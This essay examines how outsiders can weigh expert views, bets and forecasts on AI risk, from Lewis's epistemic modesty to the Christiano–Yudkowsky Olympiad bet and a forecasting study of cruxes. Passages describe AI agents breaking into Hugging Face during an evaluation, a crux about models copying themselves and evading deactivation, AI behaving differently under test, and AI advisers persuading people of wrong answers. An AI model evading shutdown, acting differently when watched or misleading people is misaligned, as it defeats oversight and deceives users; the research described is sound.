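Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argued that people should hardly ever rely on their own view of the arguments. Lewis thought that a person should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any one equally able and well-informed person, and less weight than that of someone who knows more.

In Lewis's main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of trees. After they discuss all the evidence, Adam gives an 80% probability that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice gives 40%. A third person, Oliver, knows nothing about trees and has no reason to favour either of them, so he should say 60%. Lewis thought Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, since neither has better grounds than Oliver for thinking the other made the mistake.

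Averaging Adam's and Beatrice's probabilities improves Oliver's expected Brier score, because the score squares each error. Suppose the right probability given the evidence is equally likely to be Adam's or Beatrice's. If Oliver always sides with Adam, he is exactly right half the time and off by 0.4 the other half, which adds 0.08 to his expected score. If he says 60%, he is always off by 0.2, which adds 0.04.

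Adam may feel that he is throwing away what he knows about leaves. Lewis answered that Adam's 80% already takes the leaves into account. If Adam lowers his estimate to 60% and then raises it a little because the leaves look so convincing, he has counted them twice.

Averaging opinions works best when people have the same evidence and judge it differently. Lewis borrows a puzzle from Hal Finney in which the evidence differs. Someone tosses two coins, and you see one while a friend sees the other. Both land heads, so each of you says there is a 50% chance that both are heads. Averaging leaves you at 50%. But your friend would have said zero if she had seen tails, so you can work out that both coins are heads. The reasons behind an opinion can matter more than the number, and people who only average will miss them.

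Lewis was particularly suspicious of people who think one simple argument refutes a whole group of experts. First-year economics students learn that a minimum wage must put some people out of work, because no employer will pay workers more than their labour is worth. Yet 38 American economists who were surveyed were fairly evenly divided on whether it would reduce employment for low-skilled workers. They all know the first-year argument, so they presumably know something else as well. Both sides of the AI dispute have simple arguments like this. Someone who has just thought of switching a dangerous system off, or has just realised that the system might try to prevent this, should assume that the experts who disagree with her have already heard her argument.

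Lewis also replied to *Inadequate Equilibria*, arguing that showing experts have bad incentives is not enough, because the outsider must also show that she would do better. A drug company wants favourable results whether or not its drug works, but such results are easier to get if the drug works. The company's scientists may therefore be biased and still know more than an intelligent amateur. Lewis thought that even people famous for being right against the consensus are wrong more often than they are right, though he had no data for this impression.

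Few philosophers accept strong modesty, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and give it up. Lewis admitted this awkward consequence and suggested making an exception for the question of how modest to be, a solution he called inelegant.

If everyone deferred, nobody would find new evidence. To avoid this, Lewis wanted people to keep two probabilities, one for how the arguments look to them and one for what they believe after taking account of everyone else's views. The economist Scott Sumner, for example, has spent years arguing for his own theory of monetary policy, but he said that if someone made him dictator, he should follow the consensus among economists.

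### Choosing the experts

Lewis saw that deferring is hardest when several groups could count as the experts. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have said that a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones was impossible. The physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. To choose between them, an outsider has to decide whether the question is mainly about explosives or about physics, which is hard without knowing some physics.

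In 2018 Lewis discussed the problem in public with Oliver Habryka, who ran the discussion site LessWrong. They agreed that an expert is someone who gets the answers right, whatever their title or status. Superforecasters, generalists who have proved very accurate in forecasting tournaments, can therefore outrank intelligence analysts on questions where the superforecasters' record is better. Lewis also admitted that people can get the answer they already wanted by adjusting the definition of an expert enough.

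Habryka and Lewis disagreed about how far good reasoning carries over from one subject to another. Habryka thought a few general habits improve people's judgment in almost every field. One is making rough numerical estimates, a habit he guessed only 5% to 15% of people have. On whether cold fusion is possible, he would be torn between trusting an average physicist and trusting a superforecaster who had studied the question for a week. Lewis thought most fields require a great deal of specific knowledge, and pointed out that strong chess players aren't necessarily strong at Go.

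The difference was clearest when they discussed whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Suppose a friend searches the internet for two hours and decides that it doesn't. Habryka would take the friend seriously if he knew how the friend reasoned, because he had no idea how professors of international relations reached their conclusions and doubted that most of them reasoned well about probabilities. Lewis replied that if a stranger reported the same two hours of searching, Habryka would ignore it, and that the search is no more reliable when a friend does it, or when Habryka does it himself. He would change his mind if the friend had a good record of predictions, but he rarely saw people check. (The friend would have been right about Iraq, but one case can't show which policy works better.)

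Habryka also worried that deference hinders learning. A mathematics student who accepts a strange theorem because everyone else does will learn less than one who is outraged by it and tries to disprove it. Lewis agreed, provided that the student would give a more modest answer if she had to bet her life on it. He suspected that most overconfident people would give the same answer even then.

In disputes about advanced AI, an outsider could defer to the engineers who build the systems, to superforecasters, or to people who have studied the risks for years. If these groups disagree, her reasons for choosing one will be partly arguments about AI, so she can't avoid weighing arguments. As a compromise, Lewis suggested using one's own reasoning to work out which smaller questions matter, then deferring on each. Early astronomers and rocket scientists agreed about how much acceleration a spacecraft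 would need, but the astronomers had no special knowledge of whether anyone could build an engine to produce it. An outsider could similarly ask engineers what present systems can do and economists how quickly companies will adopt them. She wouldn't need either group to predict everything that follows, but she would still have to combine their answers herself.

### How Holden Karnofsky changed his mind

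In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he didn't recommend donating to the organisation where Yudkowsky worked, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was an unusually well-informed outsider. He had first heard the institute's ideas in 2007, had spent years talking to its supporters, and had read most of Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality.

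For most of that time he relied on what experts seemed to think instead of weighing the arguments himself. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he wrote in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, the foundation he then ran, he says he felt unqualified to assess the institute's claims. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed them, so he assumed that the experts had strong objections and weren't bothering to state them. In 2010 he wrote on the GiveWell blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

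By 2012 he had decided that his objections were more than a layman's misunderstandings. One was that the institute's plan to build a safe superintelligence would probably fail. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety, he put the chance of a terrible outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. This objection challenged the institute's plan more than its fears, since it implies that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous.

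Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute ignored the difference between a *tool* and an *agent*. A tool such as Google Maps compares routes and displays the best one, but the user decides whether to take it. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work like that by default, whereas the institute assumed it would act on its own to achieve a goal. He also thought the institute's scenario depended on too many specific assumptions, especially a sudden jump to superhuman ability. And he doubted the organisation itself, which had few impressive achievements or endorsements.

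Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, said the complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute hadn't clearly answered in writing. Yudkowsky replied that calling a system a tool doesn't make it much easier to get the underlying mathematics right, so a flawed tool could be about as dangerous as a flawed agent. A systems administrator who read the post described how tools become agents in his ordinary work. He writes a program that answers a question, and once it does so reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. Companies have since done much the same with chatbots, which suggests that Karnofsky's distinction was real but that he was too confident people would keep to tools, the safer option.

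The replies and the arguments he had heard since 2007 don't seem to have changed his mind by themselves. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's concerns or afraid of seeming unserious if they discussed them, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. Fear of seeming unserious is the kind of incentive that *Inadequate Equilibria* tells outsiders to look for. If researchers would have kept quiet with or without a good rebuttal, their silence was poor evidence that they had one.

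The reception of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, surprised Karnofsky most. He had skimmed it before publication and thought its message was very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or ridicule it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky found the critics unconvincing, and he didn't see any AI researcher use his distinction between tools and agents. A conference in early 2015 strengthened his impression that the experts had no powerful rebuttal to offer.

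For example, suppose he had been 80% sure that experts had a strong unstated rebuttal, and had thought the book had a 10% chance of this reception if they did and a 50% chance if they didn't. His odds that they had one would have fallen from 4:1 to 0.8:1, a probability of about 44%. The book's popularity alone would have been evidence only that Bostrom was persuasive. The lack of a good rebuttal was more informative, because a famous book gives critics a reason to publish one.

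Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, concluded that no academic field could count as "the locus of relevant expertise" on these risks. He still cared what experts thought, but he found that most of the experts he was deferring to hadn't studied the question, so he had to judge the arguments on their merits. His views also changed when he learned about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools.

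So new events did more than new arguments to change Karnofsky's mind, and he wrote that new observations seemed to have been the main cause. The influence of new acquaintances is harder to rule out. By 2016 he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Karnofsky described his changing social circle as a relatively minor factor, but people are poor judges of how much their friends influence them. Much of what he observed about AI researchers came to him through friends. He had also grown more favourable towards the effective altruism community in general, including its concern for farm animals, which the reception of a book about AI can't explain. On the other hand, Beckstead had already commented on a draft of the 2012 criticism, so knowing him hadn't been enough to change Karnofsky's mind. We can't know what he would have concluded with different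 friends.

Lewis would probably have approved of part of this. He thought the way to test a powerful new argument is to publish it and see whether experts change their minds. By that standard, the result in 2015 was mixed. Russell agreed with the central claim, but Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the open letter that followed the conference was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. Lewis also accepted that some subjects have no real experts, and thought that biological risks, the subject he worked on, came close to this. For such subjects, he advised imagining many reasonable people examining the same question, and becoming less confident if many of them would disagree.

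## The view that predictions should be bet on and scored

Events did more than arguments to change Karnofsky's mind. People who favour bets and scored forecasts want disputants to test their views against events deliberately. They think each side should say beforehand what it expects and how confident it is, and that the side whose predictions prove more accurate should gain credibility.

On August 14, 2026, the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet about AI and economic growth on the social network X. Within two days, five people had agreed to the terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if, in any quarter through 2033, inflation-adjusted American output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year earlier. (It usually grows by about 2% a year.) Otherwise, Moll and one other person win.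 MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against the other side's $240,000.

Someone who risks $1 to win $4 breaks even if she wins one time in five. An outsider can therefore infer, without following the arguments about growth, that MacAskill's side probably puts the chance of fast growth at 20% or more and Moll's side at 20% or less. The outsider can't infer how far apart they are, since people at 19% and 21% could make the same bet. MacAskill's side may also need a chance above 20% to find the bet attractive, because if they win, Americans will be much richer and an extra dollar may matter less to the winners. If it matters half as much, the $4 prize is worth only $2 to them, and they break even at one in three.

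A bet makes exaggeration expensive. A speaker who tells an audience he is certain should be willing to risk $99 to win $1. If he privately thinks he has only an 80% chance of being right, he should expect to lose $19 on that bet, because on average he loses $19.80 from the 20% chance of being wrong and gains only 80 cents from the 80% chance of being right. Brier scores penalise the same exaggeration without a wager.

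### The Olympiad bet

In late 2021, Yudkowsky argued at length with Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who had proposed debate as a safety method, about how suddenly advanced AI would transform the world. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Christiano expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky expected a much more abrupt change, perhaps with little sign of it in economic statistics beforehand. Their positions were closer than they sound, since Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

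Christiano and Yudkowsky both wanted to make testable predictions about the next five years, but they had trouble finding any on which they differed. As Alexander put it, both thought everything would grow at a steady rate, but Yudkowsky thought this would continue only until everyone suddenly died.

They eventually found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% probability that an AI system built before the contest would win gold in at least one Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, but Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

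In July 2025, OpenAI claimed that an experimental language model had achieved gold-medal-level performance on that year's International Math Olympiad problems, under the same rules as human contestants and without tools or the internet (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). According to a later comment under Christiano's post, a prediction market on the question had resolved to yes, with his confirmation.

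The likelihood ratio is 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano had called this one *bit* of credit, meaning one doubling of the odds. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. A listener who had trusted the two men equally and took the numbers at face value would now be 67% confident that Yudkowsky was the better guide.

But neither man had thought about the question for long, and Christiano conceded in a footnote that it would be reasonable not to update much either way. One reader suggested a ratio of about 1.05 instead of 2, which would leave the listener at 51%. Another reader beat both men by giving the gold medal a 30% chance, and when somebody asked why, he said it was just an intuition. A single result isn't enough to tell whether a forecaster understands AI or guessed high.

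Christiano had also said how a gold medal would affect his view of the wider dispute. His probability of a sudden takeoff might rise from 30% to 50%. Combined with his 8% for the medal, this implies

$$P(\text{gold} \mid \text{sudden}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.08}{0.3} \approx 13\%, \qquad P(\text{gold} \mid \text{gradual}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.08}{0.7} \approx 6\%$$

So he would have found a gold medal surprising in either case, but about 2.3 times as likely if a sudden takeoff was coming.

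The actual result seems to warrant less than that. Christiano had said he would change his view less if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. OpenAI's model solved all but the last of the six problems. An AI system had reached silver-medal standard a year earlier, and OpenAI said its model hadn't relied on a narrow method designed for the task. Someone who believes in gradual progress could reasonably say that language models had been improving at everything and were now good enough to solve most of the Olympiad's problems.

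Before anyone knew the result, Alexander advised his readers to "update a little towards Eliezer, I guess" if an AI won. That advice still looks about right. After the market resolved, one commenter admitted losing track of which models of the future had led the two men to disagree.

Christiano wished they had a bigger portfolio of bets. Starting from even odds, a listener would need five independent results, each favouring the same person by a ratio of 2 to 1, to become 97% confident in him.

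### Looking for questions that would change minds

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change what the disputants believe about the main question. The Olympiad medal was a weak crux that two people had found by themselves in their spare time. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more systematic search for cruxes in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the search, and the institute published the results in March 2024.

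The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about it. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had given extinction from AI a probability below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended some of them.

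Few arguments about AI have taken place under better conditions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Members of opposite groups met on video calls every two weeks, usually with a moderator, and had to summarise each other's views. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments well. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Part of this small convergence came from events outside the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

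The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, 33 in all. Each person spent about ten minutes on a question, except for four that got about an hour each. For every question, the participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each person's answers implied about the risk if the event didn't happen.

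One of the two measures Rosenberg and colleagues used to rank the questions was *value of information*, which is how much a person expects to learn from the answer. In their example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate of the risk of catastrophe will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. This question was about as informative as the concerned group's better cruxes, yet Alice would learn only about 2% as much from its answer as from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

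*Value of discrimination* measures how much closer two people expect their views to be once they know the answer to a question. The institute's best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild".

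For example, a sceptic under the alias Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and another participant, under the alias Yael, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found these abilities, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If it didn't, Yael's forecast would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance of a positive finding, so the expected gap is about 0.22 × 30 + 0.78 × 19, or between 21 and 22 points. On the researchers' own logarithmic measure, the question would remove about 5% of the disagreement.

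So the best crux in the study would bring this pair's views closer mainly because Yael would worry less if nothing happened, not because the two moved equally toward each other.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's present probability equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. A sceptic at 0.1% therefore can't give herself more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because otherwise the average would exceed 0.1%. She can still change her mind a lot if she is surprised. After a positive finding by METR, the median sceptic would raise her estimate tenfold, to 1%, but would still be 24 percentage points below the median concerned participant.

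Some popular subjects turned out not to be cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their estimate of the risk if American growth averaged 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before deploying them. The groups put the probability of required testing at 80% and 10%, so the outcome will give some evidence about which group forecasts American policy better, even though neither thinks it matters much to the risk.

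Each group's most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic's own estimate wouldn't change if they did, and one sceptic explained that if those researchers didn't convince him now, he saw no reason to follow them later. The sceptics' top question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more in 2030. Predictions like these may not free outsiders from choosing whom to trust, because the participants had partly turned the choice of experts into a forecasting question.

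The groups came closest on a question that nobody alive will see resolved. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and very low human well-being. These were the median answers:

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
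| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The columns needn't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.) Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. But the groups differed more than the medians of 60% and 70% suggest, since at least three-quarters of the concerned group were more pessimistic than the median sceptic.

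As of October 2026, most of the cruxes still have years to run, and a question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve early only if it does happen. Events came closer to meeting the METR question's test in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's report the following month said that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. But a break-in alone doesn't meet the test, which requires all three abilities. The question may also be hard to score because "evade deactivation" could mean renting servers from several cloud companies, so that one copy always survives, or hiding inside secure computing clusters that belong to someone else, which is much harder.

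If METR or a similar group reaches that conclusion by 2030, an undecided outsider could learn more from it than the participants expect to. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%, so the likelihood ratio would be 25 in the concerned group's favour. If no such group does by then, the ratio would be 0.99 / 0.75, or about 1.3 in the sceptics' favour. She would have to discount either figure before applying it to forecasts for 2100, as with the Olympiad bet. Both kinds of forecaster may also be unreliable about AI, because in the 2022 tournament superforecasters expected the first Olympiad gold in 2035 and experts in 2030.

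### When the winner can't collect

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if they win, so Bryan Caplan, the optimist, paid first. In January 2017 he sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before January 1, 2030. Under the terms published by Caplan (2017), the world hasn't ended if biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth.

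It is tempting to conclude that Yudkowsky thought the chance of doom was at least 50%. He gets $100 for certain and pays $200 only if the world survives, so without interest he breaks even at exactly that probability. But $100 today is normally worth more than $100 in thirteen years. Suppose that, leaving doom aside, he values $100 now as much as the sum it would grow to by 2030 at a yearly rate *r* above inflation. His break-even probability is then

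$$p = 1 - \frac{(1+r)^{13}}{2}$$

The break-even probability of doom is 35% at a real interest rate of 2%, 27% at 3%, and 17% at 4%. It reaches zero at about 5.5%, so at that rate even someone who saw no danger could take Yudkowsky's side. Caplan wrote that he regarded the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

Scott Sumner asked in the comments how this differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the world ended either. His question exposes a bigger problem than the interest calculation does, which is that the break-even formula compares taking the bet only with doing nothing. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 3% above inflation should prefer the bank whatever he thinks the chance of doom is, because neither the bank nor Caplan can collect if the world ends, and the bank charges less if it doesn't. So a pessimist who turns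 down Caplan's terms isn't necessarily insincere.

Yudkowsky's acceptance isn't good evidence of his beliefs either. He said in the comments that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one that the program AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and the other that Donald Trump would not win the presidency. Caplan kept winning his bets, and Yudkowsky joked that he wanted to exploit this by having Caplan bet on the world's survival.

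Caplan's perfect record is less impressive than it sounds, because a bettor chooses his opponents. One commenter pointed out that a bettor could find ten economists who expected hyperinflation, bet each of them that it wouldn't come, win all ten bets, and still have no reason to boast about his foresight. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking everyone the same questions.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet on the same pattern. He paid Greg Colburn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date in 2030. Because the bet has less than four years to run, Colburn is in effect borrowing at 19% or more above inflation, a much worse rate than most people could get from a bank. Interest also matters less over a shorter term. At a rate of 3%, Colburn breaks even if the probability of the world ending is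 about 44%, compared with 27% for Yudkowsky. Colburn's acceptance is therefore better evidence of real pessimism, although a person might also pay $250 for the publicity.

Caplan added that AI pessimists who took their own view seriously would obviously borrow massively to enjoy the final years, and that he had never met one who claimed to be doing so. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom by 2030. It is much weaker against someone who puts the chance at 30%, because she has a 70% chance of having to repay the debt. She may also want to spend her money on trying to prevent the disaster.

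A more promising way around the payment problem is to bet on an earlier event that leaves everyone able to pay, such as explosive growth, though winning that bet wouldn't show who was right about catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants about world growth above 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group gave this a median probability of 43%, and the sceptics gave it 2%. Ten of the 22 said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that such AI had arrived.

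### When people disagree about what happened

A bet also needs both sides to agree about the result. In September 2026, people were arguing about whether a new OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached general intelligence, and much of the argument concerned one test, ARC-AGI-3. The test consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test.

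The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and the higher one from a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test. The Next Web objected in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). The foundation said it wasn't claiming that Astra was a general intelligence, and Gary Marcus disputed that it was.

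Suppose two people had bet in March on whether any AI would score 90% by the end of the year. Both could now claim to have won. The optimist could say that customers will use the model with whatever software works best, and that people also take notes when they solve puzzles. The pessimist could say that the bet was about the model, and that the extra software might account for part of the score. Both arguments have some merit, but the two could have avoided the dispute by adding a sentence in March about which harness counted.

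That sentence would not have settled whether Astra is generally intelligent, because someone can accept the 99.9% and still doubt that solving these environments is enough. The bettors can agree to go by the score alone, but the loser may then honestly say that she was still right about intelligence and had only mispredicted the score.

The Olympiad bet had a milder version of the same problem. Early in their exchange, Yudkowsky talked about what would be technically possible by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano's 8% was for a system built before the contest. Christiano apparently had to explain which version he meant in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the prediction market set up for the bet. The contest that inspired the bet had also required developers to release their system publicly beforehand, a condition Yudkowsky set aside as a foolish obstacle.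 When OpenAI announced its result, one commenter doubted that it met the bet's standards yet, and another thought it did. There was no quarrel, largely because Christiano conceded.

The parties to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* tried to prevent such arguments. They named the government data series that will decide the bet. They measure growth from the previous peak, so that a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. They count only humans as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population. If the first estimate falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the government's third estimate. If the government stops publishing the series, a neutral arbiter will decide.

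Terms this precise can differ from what people were arguing about. They don't require AI to cause the growth, so the fast-growth side could in principle win because of some other invention. The bettors presumably accepted this because it is very unlikely, and because a clause about causes would have created a new dispute.

### When people heed the warning

One of the institute's sceptics complained that the concerned group spent too much time on doom scenarios with little bearing on reality, and gave the year-2000 computer bug as an example. Many old programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Experts warned that payrolls, banks and power grids might fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and when the date arrived, very little went wrong.

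People still disagree about whether the experts were right. Programmers who worked on the repairs say that nothing happened because they fixed the problem. Critics reply that countries such as Italy and South Korea spent far less and also avoided disaster. Defenders answer that those countries depended less on old software and benefited from repairs that international suppliers had already made.

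Both sides expected a quiet New Year in places that had made thorough repairs, so the comparison between countries is better evidence. Suppose a country that had done little had a 40% chance of avoiding serious failures if the bug was dangerous, and a 95% chance if it wasn't. A quiet January there would favour the critics by a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. But if repairs made elsewhere had raised the 40% to 80%, the ratio would be only about 1.2. An outsider can't judge how strong the evidence from Italy is without knowing how much of its software other people had already fixed.

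A forecaster can partly protect herself by including people's response in her forecast. If she thinks a disaster is 60% likely when nobody acts, but expects people to act, she should publish a number lower than 60%. Some of the institute's participants had neglected this. One lowered his estimate from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which he said he hadn't really included in his original model. Another lowered hers from 60% to 30%, partly because public attitudes to AI had changed. If everyone survives, her original 60% will score badly, although warnings like hers may have helped change those attitudes.

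She could also make the forecast conditional, giving one probability of disaster if governments regulate AI and another if they don't. A bet can work the same way, with both sides taking their money back if the condition isn't met. If her warning led to regulation, she would neither win nor lose a bet on what would happen without it. That is fairer than losing, but people would never find out whether she was right.

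Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread. The median concerned participant put the risk at 18% if a set of AI regulations passed and at about 28% if they didn't. Most participants seem to have considered both the effect of the regulations and what their passage would reveal about the world, so the ten-point difference isn't an estimate of how much the regulations would reduce the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that governments might pass such laws because AI had already done something alarming, in which case their passage could be a sign of greater danger even if the laws themselves reduced it.

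Engineers working on the year-2000 bug could avoid much of this. They could set the clock forward on a copy of a system and see whether it failed, without waiting for the date or leaving the real system unrepaired. METR tries to do something similar for AI with its tests for self-copying, but an AI system may behave differently in a test than it does outside one. The engineers didn't have this problem, because a two-digit date behaves the same way on a copy as on the original.

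## Whether hearing both sides leads judges to the right answer

Nobody can yet check who is right about 2040, but researchers can have people argue about questions whose answers the researchers know and count how often the right side wins. The right side should win clearly more often than the wrong one if open argument favours the truth, and about as often if persuasion has little to do with truth.

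Researchers have used two designs. In *one-sided advice*, which they call consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer. In *two-sided debate*, two speakers argue for opposite answers in front of the same judge. The two designs give such different results that averaging them would be a mistake.

### One adviser and no opponent

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments with a single adviser. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend, whether or not it was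 correct. The adviser was usually an AI model, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, but in part of the last experiment it was another participant.

In the last of the first experiment's five conversations, participants discussed a question they felt unsure about, and the AI adviser always defended the answer they had rejected. The AI advisers changed participants' minds 79% of the time. Participants' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, but the share who were right went from 51% to 47%.

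Participants who have just seen an adviser make mistakes may reject its next claim for that reason alone. Jones and colleagues therefore measured the truth advantage only in conversations where the adviser's record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. In those conversations, AI advisers persuaded 81% of the people they disagreed with when they had the right answer and 71% when they had the wrong one. Most of this gap came from participants' first conversations. In their final conversations the figures were 81% and 78%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

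For the larger gap, the likelihood ratio is 0.81 / 0.71, or about 1.14. A participant who initially thought the adviser was as likely to be right as wrong, and was then convinced, should have raised her estimate that the adviser was right only from 50% to 53%.

The advantage depended on how confident participants were in their first answer. The researchers estimated it at about one percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Nearly all of the increase came from people whose first answer was right. The AI could persuade about 82% of them to switch to the wrong answer if they were 50% confident, but only about 60% if they were 90% confident. Presumably, someone who knows why her answer is right can check the AI's argument against what she knows.

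This protects fewer people than it might seem to. The researchers had chosen questions that people find hard, and participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their answers. Of those confident answers, 45% were wrong. Participants who felt sure and resisted the adviser couldn't tell whether they were rejecting a false claim or a correction.

Being right helped human advisers more. In their final conversations, they succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 33% when arguing for the wrong one, a likelihood ratio of about 2. But about half the time they had to argue against the answer they themselves had given, and in those cases the figures were 74% and 26%. When they defended their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%, a gap that could be due to chance. Much of the advantage human advisers had when they argued for the right answer may therefore arise because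 people find it hard to defend something they think is false. The speakers in Toronto presumably believed what they said, so the smaller gap is the better guide to debates like theirs.

A few falsehoods were hard even for the AI to defend. One question described a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and asked when it would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, because the starter doubles once more by day 10. When the AI had to argue for day 5, it conceded 54% of the time. It never conceded on 11 of the 30 questions. The sourdough question has high demonstrability, like the four-card puzzle, so a participant can show in one sentence that the AI's answer is wrong.

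### Learning whom to trust

Jones and colleagues also tested whether people stop listening to an adviser who keeps being wrong. For some participants, the AI defended the right answer in all four of their first conversations. For others, it defended the wrong answer in all four. Participants learned from this record when the researchers revealed the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the AI that had always been right persuaded 95% of participants, and the AI that had always been wrong persuaded 61%.

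When the researchers revealed nothing, the figures were 90% and 89%. A later experiment repeated the comparison with questions that participants had answered correctly and confidently. Without feedback, the AI with the very poor record persuaded 48% of them to give up the right answer, compared with 38% for the AI with the perfect record. The difference could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that participants had learned which AI to distrust.

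This happened even though participants had often resisted the false claims in the earlier conversations. They kept their own answer but didn't conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Listeners in the mock-witness experiments did lower their opinion of a confident witness who made a mistake, but the experimenters had told them about the mistake.

People who asked for advice about 2040 would be in the position of the participants who got no feedback.

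### How much an adviser can say in a few minutes

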